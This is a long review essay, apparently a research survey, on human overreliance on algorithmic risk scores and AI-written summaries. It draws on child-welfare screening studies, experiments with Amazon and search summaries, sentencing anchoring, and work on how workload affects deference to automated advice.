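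A larger but less controlled study suggests that such effects may not last. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared morning and afternoon meetings in a large western county, where a technical quirk meant the program could display scores only in the morning. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk referrals, but not higher-risk ones. The score's influence faded over time.

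### What workers say about the score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which covered 207 referrals. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral, including about three on the family's history and four and a half on the new report. Some teams, chosen at random, could use a risk score from 1 to 20. They were told to open it only after they had discussed the referral and reached an initial view.

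Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and dismissed those in between, much as one judge in Esthappan's interviews did. One worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means." The screen also displayed the chance of foster care at each score, which could have helped, but the teams talked only about the 1-to-20 score.

When the score matched their view, teams acknowledged it and moved on. When it didn't, they usually explained why they thought the tool was wrong. They complained that it gave too much weight to history and to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, and didn't account for context. One team closed a referral despite a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns about drug or alcohol use. Another thought a score was too low because the only past record was a drunk-driving charge, while the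 new report described a family breaking down after a divorce.

Much of this criticism was fair, since the tool had no access to the new report, but some was mistaken. For example, workers assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, although this tool did not use criminal records. Eiermann and colleagues also never saw a team question a score that matched its own judgment, which could be a subtle form of overreliance. If a family has no history, a low score is weak evidence about whether the new allegation is true, yet it may still reassure a team that has just decided to close the case.

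The researchers found only two referrals in which a high score changed the decision, both times by prompting workers to reconsider the allegation. In one, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker brought up the child's cuts again and pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, the team was going to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a worker was uncomfortable closing it, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral.

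Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical link between the scores and the decisions, but they had too few referrals to rule out a large one. By a rough calculation, their data are consistent with a ten-point rise in the score nearly doubling the odds of an investigation, or cutting them by more than half. The Colorado trial also found almost no link between scores and investigations, even though access to the score changed which children the teams chose. The recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, and the workers knew that researchers would study them, so their habits may have been different later.

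### When the score was wrong

Overriding a risk score makes sense only if workers can tell when it is wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County accidentally tested whether they could. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool for hotline screeners that predicted both foster care and further referrals, and displayed the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's foster care score was 18 or more, the screen labeled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

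Until February 2019, a fault caused the program to read some family records as zero. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, but the wrong ones tended to be too low. The screeners did not know about the fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown up to the end of 2017 with the correct ones, which could be recalculated later.

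Screeners and their supervisors investigated 66% of the cases with the mandatory label and overrode the label in the rest. Where the label was a mistake, they still investigated 57%. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases that displayed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest.

Before the tool's introduction, screeners investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the label. Afterward they investigated 71% of such cases, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%. They seem to have used the score and still noticed many of its errors.

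The most likely reason is that screeners could still open the records. When the program read a parent's past involvement with the agency as zero, the correct information was in the county's database, and screeners knew how to find it. The tool did not list the facts behind its score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that such a list might have exposed the fault, but might also have reassured screeners enough to stop checking the database.

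The test has some weaknesses. A "correct" score is what the model would have predicted with the right data, so a decision that matches it is not necessarily a good one. Records also change as a case develops, for instance when a different adult turns out to be the suspected abuser. If investigations added information that raised the recalculated score, screeners would appear to have detected errors that did not exist when they made their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes had little effect. Investigators' later findings also support the screeners' decisions. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services in more than half of those whose scores were too low and in 15% of the others.

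Screeners are more likely to rely too much on a risk score when it is too high than when it is too low. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) accounted for the details of each referral and compared incorrect scores with correct scores of the same size. Screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low, but less than four points less likely to investigate when it was too high. They may find it harder to notice an inflated score, or they may think it safer to investigate a family unnecessarily than to miss a child in danger.

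### Newer workers and the score

Cheng and Chouldechova compared senior and junior screeners in Allegheny County, using 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to the end of 2019. The senior screeners had learned to read the records before the risk-scoring tool existed, and the junior screeners were permanent staff who joined afterward. Each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the chance that a senior screener would recommend an investigation, and 1.1 percentage points for a junior screener. Between the bottom and the top of the scale, that is a difference of about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors.

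Junior screeners followed the score more closely than senior screeners, but the difference was modest. Experience alone does not explain it, because temporary workers followed the score about as loosely as seniors did. Senior screeners investigated more families at every score, but the data do not show which group made better decisions.

Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that juniors were worse at catching the faulty scores, which would have been the clearest sign of overreliance. This is reassuring, but the juniors worked in an office with experienced colleagues who still knew how to work without the tool. An agency with high turnover could eventually have no such colleagues left.

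### What a rating loses

The screeners in Allegheny County could correct the score because they had the underlying records. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* suggests what would be lost if an agency kept only the structured data. For about 2,000 cases from Washington State, the study compared caseworkers' notes on each family with the standard form on which they rated a list of risk factors from 0 to 5 after an investigation. Earlier researchers had turned the notes into numerical codes, which made it possible to count how often the notes and ratings disagreed.

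| Risk factor | Notes described a risk but the form had "no risk" | Form had a moderate or high risk but the notes described none |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's negative emotional state | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Child's difficult behavior | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Child unable to protect themselves | 2.3% | 45.4% |

The middle column shows percentages of the cases in which the notes described that risk, and the right column shows percentages of the cases in which they did not. Someone who saw only the form would have missed an unsafe home in nearly a third of the cases where the caseworker had written about one.

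These are not error rates, because the same caseworker produced both accounts and either could be right. The two could also differ and both be accurate. For example, a caseworker might record on the form that someone had sexually abused a child, and explain in the notes that the mother had since made the child safe. The next reader would need the notes to learn why the child was no longer in danger.

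The ratings also include caseworkers' judgments, which look more objective than they are when expressed as a number. The caseworker's rating of a parent's "cooperation with agency" was one of the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. A parent who got on badly with a caseworker could therefore receive a higher risk rating, and someone who saw only the number would not know why.

This is the best evidence here that condensing a family's situation loses nuance, but it comes from a study of forms that people filled in, which did not test whether the forms led to worse decisions. The Colorado and Allegheny tools draw mainly on administrative records and avoid some of these subjective ratings, but they still cannot use an explanation that exists only in a caseworker's notes.

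### When the score replaces the file

Northampton County has used its risk score both alongside the case file and as a substitute for reading it. *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*, from LehighValleyNews.com, describes an earlier trial run in which the first screener did not see the score. If the screener decided against an investigation, a supervisor had to approve the decision and ran the case through the tool. If the score was between 1 and 8, the supervisor did not have to read the file, and the county dropped the case.

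In this arrangement the score replaced the second reading, which exists to catch the first screener's mistakes. That may be a reasonable way to save time, since the county put the chance of foster care within a year at roughly 1% for children in the lowest of its five risk categories. But a low predicted chance of foster care does not mean that the screener understood the report. If a screener overlooked a worrying detail about a family with little history, the score could easily be low and nobody else would read the file. In the later randomized trial, by contrast, supervisors received the score together with the case records.

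Agencies can also limit who sees a score. Allegheny County's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that screeners and supervisors see the score but keep their discretion. Investigators and caseworkers never see it, so the person who visits the home has to form a view of the family without it. Colorado's investigators did not have the tool either.

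A score most clearly supplements the file when workers have already read the allegation, know that the score does not cover it, and can open the records behind the score. The Colorado teams met these conditions, though they had no explanation of why a particular score was high or low. They also had to agree on a decision aloud, which makes it harder for one tired person to rely on the score alone. A screener working alone with the same tool, under a rule that low scores need no further reading, would have much less reason to open the file.

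## Reading an AI summary before or after its sources

The social workers in Douglas County had instructions to discuss each referral before opening the risk score. That order makes sense if a summary influences people less once they have read the case file and formed a view. Most systems show the summary first. The caseworker in the benefits office finds it at the top of her screen, and Amazon shows customers an AI-written paragraph beginning "Customers say" above the reviews it condenses. The experiments on order have mostly involved shoppers and other members of the public, who are easier to recruit than officials.

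### Amazon's review summaries

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of order in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and methods recorded in advance. The 278 participants, all US residents, imagined that a friend had asked them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags.

Participants considered each product in three stages. They first saw its title, picture and description from Amazon. Some then read the AI summary followed by four customer reviews, while the others read the reviews first. After each stage, participants rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

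The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, and participants saw the different combinations across the four products. The reviews were real and had one or two stars (negative) or four or five (positive), but participants saw only the text. For the summaries, the researchers rewrote Amazon's own paragraph into a positive and a negative version that judged the same features in opposite ways. For example, the camera's autofocus was fast in one version and slow in the other.

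These summaries contain no number for a reader to move toward, so the weight of advice does not apply. Wang and colleagues instead counted how many points a rating moved in the direction of what the person had just read:

$$\text{directional influence} = (\text{rating after} - \text{rating before}) \times v$$

Here *v* is +1 for a positive source and −1 for a negative one. Suppose a participant rates the camera 4 after seeing the description, then reads a negative summary and lowers her rating to 2. The summary's influence is (2 − 4) × (−1) = 2. She then reads positive reviews and returns to her original rating of 4, so the reviews' influence is also (4 − 2) × 1 = 2.

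On average, attitudes moved 0.64 points toward the summary and intentions to buy moved 0.61 points. About half of the attitude ratings did not change, so the rest moved by roughly 1.3 points on average.

The summary had much more influence on people who had not yet read the reviews. It moved their attitudes by 0.89 points, compared with 0.39 for people who had. The researchers' fitted model also gives separate figures for positive and negative summaries:

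| Movement in attitude toward the summary | Summary read first | Reviews read first |
|---|---|---|
| Positive summary | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |
| Negative summary | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |

Negative summaries changed participants' ratings more than positive ones did, and they account for most of the effect of order. The limits of the rating scale may explain some of this. Sellers write product descriptions to sell, so many participants probably liked the product to begin with, and their ratings had more room to fall than to rise. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the previous rating, but they made the same adjustment for positive and negative summaries, which would not fully solve the problem.

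The summary probably does lose influence when people read it second. The limits of the scale could also make any source look weaker in second place, because people who have just read something similar have less room to change their answers. But the reviews moved people about as much in second place as in first.

The summary and the reviews had similar influence when they agreed, but when they conflicted, the reviews moved attitudes about 0.7 points more. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that, in cases of conflict, people ended up closer to the reviews whichever they had read first. Reading the summary first may therefore matter most for people who then read nothing else. Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears.

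The experiment does not show why the reviews influenced participants more than the summary did. One negative review described a camera shutter that jammed during a photoshoot, while the summary mentioned only negative feedback about reliability. Participants may have found such details more convincing, or they may have distrusted AI, like the one who wrote "I listen to people over AI." A group that read summaries by human writers would have helped separate these explanations.

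### Influence that people did not notice

After rating each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how much each had helped them decide. The reviews ranked as the most helpful, with an average rank of 1.33, compared with 2.31 for the description and 2.36 for the summary.

Wang and colleagues checked these rankings against the changes in each person's ratings. In about two-thirds of cases, people gave the higher rank to whichever had changed their rating more, the summary or the reviews. In about 28% of cases they wrongly ranked the reviews higher, and in about 5% they wrongly ranked the summary higher.

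The size of this gap is uncertain. The paper also states that the summary had more influence than the reviews in about 27–28% of all cases. Taken literally, the two figures mean that participants almost never recognized when the summary had influenced them more. That is hard to reconcile with the modest correlation the paper reports between the summary's rank and its influence.

The measure also favors whatever people read first. Suppose a summary persuades someone that a leash is badly made, and four reviews then confirm it with stories of broken clips. The summary gets all the credit for the change, but the person could reasonably call the reviews more helpful. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs to be repeated with a direct question about influence.

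Still, the errors were mostly in one direction, which is a problem for any evaluation that only asks users whether a summary affected them. If officials are at all like these shoppers, some who told the Home Office that its asylum summaries had not swayed them could have been wrong. Comparing the decisions of people who did and did not see a summary is safer, as is recording each person's view before and after they read it. Warnings to distrust AI may not help much, since these participants already ranked the summaries low but still moved toward them.

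### Summaries that leave out one side

Wang and colleagues' summaries sometimes contradicted the reviews. An earlier experiment tested a less obvious fault, summaries that gave only one side of the argument. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order. Four described benefits, four harms, and four were neutral.

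Some participants saw only these results. For the others, the page also had a summary of about 100 words, either at the top or in the middle. GPT-4o had been instructed to mention only the benefits or only the harms, and it wrote the summary from the same results, so the summary added no new information.

It still changed opinions. On a six-point scale, attitudes were 0.38 points more favorable with a summary of benefits than with no summary, and 0.40 points less favorable with a summary of harms. These effects were almost equal, so the much stronger effect of negative summaries in the Amazon experiment may not generalize.

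The summary's position mattered less than it did for shoppers. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by about 0.15 points for benefits, which could be chance, and 0.26 for harms. The move had no detectable effect on people's intentions or policy support. But a summary in the middle of a page is still visible from the start or soon after, so this was a weaker test of order than making people finish the reviews first.

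People spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one, so they may have spent less time on the results. They could not click on the results to learn more, and a real search summary would usually mention both sides.

A summary that mentions both sides can also mislead. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, asked 144 people to read simulated online discussions of political topics. Some saw a text summary of the main arguments, and others saw the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The text summaries made polarized discussions look balanced, and readers changed their opinions less. The percentages instead pulled people toward the majority view more strongly than the comments alone did.

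This is the clearest measurement so far of a summary losing nuance. Besides the arguments themselves, a discussion shows how many people hold each view and how strongly. A paragraph that gives each side one sentence leaves that information out. In a child-protection file, "some professionals raised concerns while others did not" could describe nine worried teachers and one untroubled neighbor, or the reverse.

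It is less clear that the readers were worse off. People may be right to resist a lopsided discussion, because the number of commenters who hold a view is poor evidence for it. According to CHI 2026 map's *Narratives and Perspectives*, a review of the paper, an AI model also wrote the discussions, and the experiment fixed how long people had to read them.

Summaries may improve a discussion. In two preregistered experiments reported in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) found that AI summaries led people to write better comments but engage less. The summaries did not systematically make the conversation more toxic.

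### A judge's proposal to move the number

If summaries have more influence when people read them first, an obvious remedy is to put them later. Bennett (2014), in *Confronting Cognitive “Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases In Federal Sentencing*, proposed this for a number that American judges see before sentencing. Bennett, a federal judge in Iowa, had sentenced more than 4,000 people.

Before each sentencing, the probation office gives the judge a presentence report on the crime and the defendant. The report includes a recommended sentencing range from a table in the Federal Sentencing Guidelines. Judges had to follow the guidelines until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Many judges disliked the guidelines, yet most sentences stayed about as long as before. Bennett blames anchoring, because the reports give the recommended range before most of the other information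 a judge must consider.

Bennett draws partly on experiments with real judges. In one German study, a prosecutor's sentencing demand influenced experienced criminal judges even though it came from a throw of dice. Experience made the judges more certain of their judgments but did not protect them from the anchor. Bennett also notes that people in anchoring experiments tend to deny that the anchor affected them, much as the shoppers underrated the summary's influence.

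Under his proposal, the report would begin with the defendant's history and the other non-numerical information. The judge would read this and write down a tentative range. The report would give the guideline range only after that, along with other figures such as the average sentence for the offense. A judge whose range differed from the guidelines would have to think about why and decide how much weight to give the guidelines. The proposal would not require a change in the law.

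Bennett does not think reordering the report would be enough by itself. He considers the tentative range the key step because it commits the judge to a view before the recommendation appears.

The proposal is plausible, but Bennett did not test it. As he acknowledges, some judges stay within the guidelines because they agree with them or want similar defendants to get similar sentences, and a new page order would not change that. Judges also depart from the guidelines fairly often. In fiscal year 2011, they sentenced below the guideline range without the government's backing in 18.6% of cases and above it in 1.9%.

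The tentative range could also become an anchor. A judge who has written down 40 months may be reluctant to move far from it, whatever the guidelines recommend. This reluctance would improve sentencing only if judges do better on their own than the guidelines do.

### When the score came first

Researchers who study the risk of reoffending have the opposite worry. Risk scales that turn a few facts into a score by fixed rules generally predict reoffending better than unstructured judgment. But professionals often override the scores, almost always to rate the risk higher, and this makes the predictions worse. Some scholars therefore recommend that assessors start with the most relevant facts and see the rest of the file later.

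Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested this with 308 people, most of whom had no experience of risk assessment. After a short training video, participants read about a fictitious man imprisoned for raping a colleague. They scored him on a short scale based on his age and criminal record, and then learned that the correct result was below-average risk, meaning a 12% chance of a new violent or sexual offense within five years.

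One group received only the facts needed to apply the scale. The other two also received details that the scale did not use but that made the man seem dangerous, such as his lack of empathy for the victim. One of these groups read everything before applying the scale, and the other read the extra details only after seeing the score. Participants then said whether they would rate the risk higher than the score, lower or the same.

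People who read the extra details departed from the score more often, and the order in which they read them made almost no difference. 76% of those who read the details first departed from the score, as did 72% of those who read them last, compared with 48% of those who never saw them. Nearly all who departed from the score thought the risk was higher than it indicated.

Oberlader and Verschuere calculated that their data were about 7.5 times more likely if the order had no effect than if it helped. However, a quarter of the participants had applied the scale incorrectly, and excluding them lowered the ratio to 2.75, which is weak evidence.

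These results count somewhat against Bennett's premise. If an early number anchored people as strongly as he believes, those who saw the score before the upsetting details should have stayed closer to it. But the experiment may have hidden such an effect, because participants had to give their assessments relative to the score, which reminded everyone of it at the end. The experiment also left out the step Bennett considers essential, writing down one's own view before learning the score.

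The results are easier to reconcile with those of the Amazon experiment. In both, vivid details had about the same influence whether people read them early or late. Amazon's summary had less influence when people read it second, perhaps because they had already read the reviews and thought they knew what customers had to say. The details about the offender, by contrast, were new to people whenever they read them.

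Oberlader and Verschuere suggest another reason the order made no difference. They gave participants no rule for combining the score with everything else, so people could give the man's lack of empathy as much weight as they liked. A standard for when and how far to depart from a score might make the order more useful.

The assumed source of bias also differs between the two experiments. Oberlader and Verschuere wanted people to stay close to a score that research supports, while someone reading an AI summary may need the file to correct the summary. Putting the file first makes more sense when the summary is less reliable than the file.

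### From shoppers to officials

The general patterns in the shopping and search experiments probably apply to officials better than the exact numbers do. The Amazon experiment measured deference rather than overreliance, because whether someone likes a dog leash has no right or wrong answer. The participants also had little at stake, while an official has a legal duty to consider the evidence and may have to defend the decision on appeal.

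That duty might reduce a summary's influence. In the search experiment, the summary's position affected attitudes but had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views, which are closer to a decision. Knowledge of the topic may also help, since summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about it, though summaries of harms did not. But the dice still affected the German judges, who had both duties and experience.

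The purpose of the task also matters. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) added summaries to a search engine that social scientists use to find studies and data rather than quick answers. The 30 participants rarely expanded the summaries to read them in full. They reported slightly less effort and more confidence when summaries were available, but the differences could easily be due to chance. An official checking a particular fact in a file may also leave the summary mostly unread, while one who has to decide twenty cases by Friday has more reason to use it.

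In other ways, official work is probably riskier. Four short reviews take a minute or two to read, far less time than an asylum transcript. Wang and colleagues expect summaries to become more attractive when there are too many reviews to skim. The reviews corrected the summary because everyone in the experiment received them, but an official under pressure may never reach the page that would correct the summary she read.

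The conflicts in the Amazon experiment were also easy to notice. When the summary praised a camera that the reviews condemned, or the reverse, people were less likely to feel they had enough information (81%, compared with 89% when the two agreed). The benefits caseworker sees no such conflict unless she reaches the employer's letter.

If officials read the whole file before the summary, the summary can't orient them to the case, as it did in the Home Office pilot, and it may save them little time. It could still help them catch what they had missed or forgotten, although the experiments on order did not test this. An agency could test both uses by randomly showing the summary before the file in some cases and after it in others. Experienced reviewers who don't know the order could then look for important facts that the official overlooked in each decision.

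## Whether a heavier load makes people defer more

The shoppers in the Amazon experiment had four short reviews to read, whereas the caseworker in the benefits office has to close a 180-page file and nineteen others by Friday. She will probably rely on the summary more than someone with ten pages and a free afternoon. The review of automation bias by Goddard and colleagues lists workload, task complexity and time pressure among the conditions that affect it. But "load" can mean several things, and an experiment that raises one of them may leave the others unchanged.

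The caseworker's load may be heavy because the file is long, because it is difficult (two doctors disagree about the man's back, for instance), because she has little time for it, or because many other claimants are waiting. These problems often occur together, but they don't have to. Two pages of contradictory medical opinions are harder to assess than 180 pages of duplicate forms. The worry about summaries is mostly about length, but much of the evidence that seems to support it is about difficulty.

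### Crowds and mazes

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three online experiments with about 1,500 people in total. Each person guessed how many people were in each of ten photographs of crowds, received advice and guessed again. The crowds ranged from 15 to 5,000 people. Each easy photograph was a corner of a hard one, enlarged to the same size. The advice was labelled as coming either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 people, but was otherwise identical.

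People followed advice more when the pictured crowd was large. In the first experiment, the weight of advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.15 higher for hard pictures than for easy ones. Most of that increase occurred whether the advice came from an algorithm or from other people. In separate models for the two sources, difficulty added about 0.17 to the weight of the algorithm's advice and 0.13 to the weight of other people's. The small extra effect for algorithms, a little under 0.04, appeared in all three experiments.

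The advice in the first two experiments was always the true number, so none of this was overreliance. In the third, half of the advice was double the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight, and the drop was slightly larger when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a crowd.

Difficulty also affected how well people told good advice from bad, but the paper does not state the direction. If its coding of the variables applies to this result, the extra weight people gave to good advice disappeared for hard pictures. That would be more worrying than the main finding, because it would mean people looking at a dense crowd could no longer tell that a number was double what it should be.

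Bogert and colleagues cite two studies with different results. In one, difficulty made no difference to people's preference for algorithmic advice, and in the other, people relied on algorithms less as the task got harder. Counting a crowd is also a poor stand-in for reading a file, because a picture of 5,000 people is no longer than a picture of 15 and has no equivalent of a letter on page 140 that would correct the advice.

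The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are more relevant to overreliance, because the researchers measured how often people accepted a wrong answer. In the first study, 340 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares across. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot study. Half the participants saw only the suggestion. The others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and the route went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

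People who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong answers in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. The highlighted route made no clear difference in the easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the hardest ones. In a maze 50 squares across, noticing that a highlighted route crosses a wall takes much less work than tracing a path through the maze.

Later studies in the series varied the other parts of this trade-off. The highlighted route reduced overreliance more than written directions such as "left, up, right", which people had to match to the maze themselves. In another study, of 114 people, overreliance fell as the reward for a correct answer rose. In the last study, 76 people assigned a higher monetary value to explanations that were easier to understand or came with harder mazes.

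These results suggest that the effort of checking matters more than the difficulty of the task. A hard task with a quick check may lead to less overreliance than a moderately hard task without one. But a harder maze also makes people more likely to try to check the suggestion, fail and accept it, and the researchers' measure doesn't distinguish them from people who never tried. Most participants also received a flat $4 for about 20 minutes, so they earned nothing extra by taking more care.

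In a review of earlier research, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) also concluded that automation bias seems to be linked to the mental load of a task. Specialists in how people work with machines had mostly believed that the bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once, as pilots do. The review found it in single tasks too, typically when people were making a diagnosis and the system's output was complex to check. However, few of the reviewed studies reported a statistical comparison with people who had no automated help. Tasks that are harder to check also differ in many other ways, and a review cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of mental load.

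### Prescribing with wrong alerts

Lyell, Magrabi, Coiera and colleagues (2017) tested the idea more directly in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, and their results did not support it. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient came with a short history and a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient.

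In some cases the software gave no alerts. In others it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In the rest it failed to mention the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one, so a student could make an omission error, a commission error or both. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against the system's built-in drug reference.

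The researchers also varied the amount of information. Short cases had six items, including three medicines to prescribe, and long cases had 17, including eight medicines. Any item could affect whether a medicine was safe, so longer cases had more combinations to check. This experiment therefore comes closer than the others on load to testing the effect of file length.

| Share of students who made the error | Short case | Long case |
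|---|---|---|
| **Prescribed the dangerous medicine** | | |
| No alerts | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| Correct alert | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| Wrong alert | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| **Left out the safe medicine** | | |
| No alerts | 3.3% | 12.5% |
| Correct alert | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Wrong alert | 69.2% | 64.2% |

Wrong alerts did a great deal of harm and correct ones a great deal of good, but the length of the case hardly mattered. If people rely more on the software when they have more to read, a wrong alert should add more errors to a long case than to a short one. With *E* as the error rate, the effect of load is

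$$(E_{\text{wrong alert}} - E_{\text{no alerts}})_{\text{long}} - (E_{\text{wrong alert}} - E_{\text{no alerts}})_{\text{short}}$$

For the dangerous medicine, this is 26.7 minus 33.3, or about −7 percentage points. Wrong alerts therefore did slightly less damage in the long cases, though chance could easily explain the difference. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is 16 points either way, so a large increase in overreliance is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

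Interruptions made no clear difference either. In a separate set of short cases, the system interrupted students while they were looking at drug information and made them calculate a dose before they could continue. When the alerts were wrong, 79.3% of the interrupted students prescribed the dangerous medicine, almost exactly the same share as without an interruption. Interrupted students were somewhat less likely to act on the false warning (59.5% compared with 69.2%), but again this could be chance. The half-finished prescription was still on the screen when they returned to the task, which probably helped them resume.

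The test of length has some weaknesses. Without alerts, students missed about as many dangerous medicines in the long cases as in the short ones, so the extra information may not have made them much harder to spot. The long and short cases also involved different patients and prescribing errors. And the typical student finished even a long case in under five and a half minutes.

An earlier experiment by Goddard's team, described by Lyell and colleagues, avoids the first weakness. General practitioners chose drugs for a series of patients. On their own, they were less accurate when the cases were difficult, but difficulty did not affect how often they followed wrong advice. Bailey and Scerbo found the opposite. People monitoring an automated system did worse when they had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading than when the danger zones were marked on gauges. Load may affect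 monitoring a display over a long period more than it affects deciding one case at a time.

### How the students checked

The prescribing software recorded when students opened the drug reference and for how long. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) uses these records to show that the alerts partly replaced students' own checking. When students opened the reference at all, they spent 34% of their time on it if they had no alerts, 27% if the alerts were wrong and 18% if the alerts were correct. Those who looked up the relevant medicine made fewer errors.

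Students spent 19.5% of their time on the reference in long cases and 33.6% in short ones. Given the typical time per case, that is roughly a minute in both. This estimate is crude because the percentages exclude cases in which the student never opened the reference. If it is about right, students spent about 18 seconds checking each medicine on the list in a short case and about eight seconds in a long one.

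This resembles the pattern in the accounting experiments, but the analysis found no sign that the drop was larger when students had alerts, so it is not evidence that they deferred more to the alerts. Students were also about as likely to open the page on the relevant medicine in long cases as in short ones. They seem to have checked longer cases less thoroughly without relying more on the software.

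Of the students who looked up a medicine that a false alert had flagged, 46% still left it out, even though the reference contradicted the alert. Some may have skimmed the page, and others may have read it and trusted the alert anyway. So a log showing that an official opened page 140 would be weak evidence that she took in its contents.

Another result from the same experiment fits poorly with the idea that overload causes automation bias. Students rated the long cases as more mentally demanding, but *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* reports that those who missed the dangerous medicine experienced lower cognitive load than those who caught it.

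A likely explanation is that checking is hard work. A student who compares eight medicines with a patient's test results will find the case more tiring than one who waits for an alert. Relying on the software would then cause the low load rather than result from it. The finding makes it risky to judge overreliance by how burdened people say they feel, since a caseworker who reads only the four-line summary may feel little burden. It does not show that overloaded people check more carefully.

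### More options to choose from

If having many options confuses people, they might choose an algorithm simply because its better record is easy to defend. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues tested this with 200 German students in *Choice Overload as an antidote to algorithm aversion* (2024). Each student advised an imaginary skin cancer patient on who should interpret the patient's scans and other results. A doctor would be right 60% of the time and a computer program 70% of the time, and the student earned €4 if the diagnosis was correct.

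Half of the students chose between one doctor and one program. The other half chose among three of each, all with the same success rates. With two options, 67% chose the program, and with six, 56% chose one of the programs. This difference was the opposite of what was predicted, but chance could explain it.

The change was concentrated among women, whose use of the algorithm fell from 70.5% to 46.5%, while men's stayed about the same (64.3% and 63.2%). This is weak evidence of a gender difference, because the experiment included only 87 women, the researchers had expected the opposite result, and a rough calculation suggests that the gap between the women's change and the men's could be due to chance.

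Having more options did slow the decision. Women took an average of 33 seconds with six options and 16 with two, and men took 23 and 12. But two of the added doctors may have sounded reassuring whatever their success rates, since one worked with a colleague and the other followed an international diagnostic plan. Students also had no patient file to read. A program was always the better choice, so the students who chose a doctor relied too little on the algorithm.

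### More people waiting

Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, varied how quickly work arrived. Participants recommended jokes to simulated customers who queued on screen. For each customer, they saw ratings of four jokes and chose one of eight others, and they could click a button for an algorithm's recommendation. According to the published instructions, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average when the load was high. Pay depended on how much customers liked the jokes and how long they waited.

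Participants were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when the load was high, and also when the algorithm was better. Those with the better algorithm made better recommendations than people with no algorithm, while those with the worse one did slightly worse than people with none. The published summary of the results does not report whether a high load increased the harm from the worse algorithm.

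Pressure may be only part of the reason. Busy participants also served more customers, so they saw the results of the algorithm's advice more often. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2022), an earlier version of the research, found that the effect of load grew over time and attributed this to the extra experience and feedback. Officials rarely get such feedback, so a backlog could increase their reliance on a tool without helping them learn when to trust it.

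Participants with an algorithm worked faster than those without one only when the load was high and the algorithm was good. *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, the University of Michigan's account of the research, says that the participants, about 400 in all, were averse to using the algorithm for fast decisions. Some seem to have spent time deciding whether to follow the algorithm's advice before following it.

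Evidence on deadlines also suggests that pressure increases deference. Filiz and colleagues cite a forecasting experiment by Jung and Seiter in which greater time pressure made people less reluctant to use an algorithm. Neither that experiment nor the joke experiment involved a file that people could have read more fully with more time.

### A busy child-protection agency

Field data from child protection show a different response to heavy workload. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, an undated working paper, analyses 40,647 referrals to an agency in the northeastern United States between 2017 and 2022. The agency appears to be Allegheny County's, since the paper cites that county's documentation as the agency's own.

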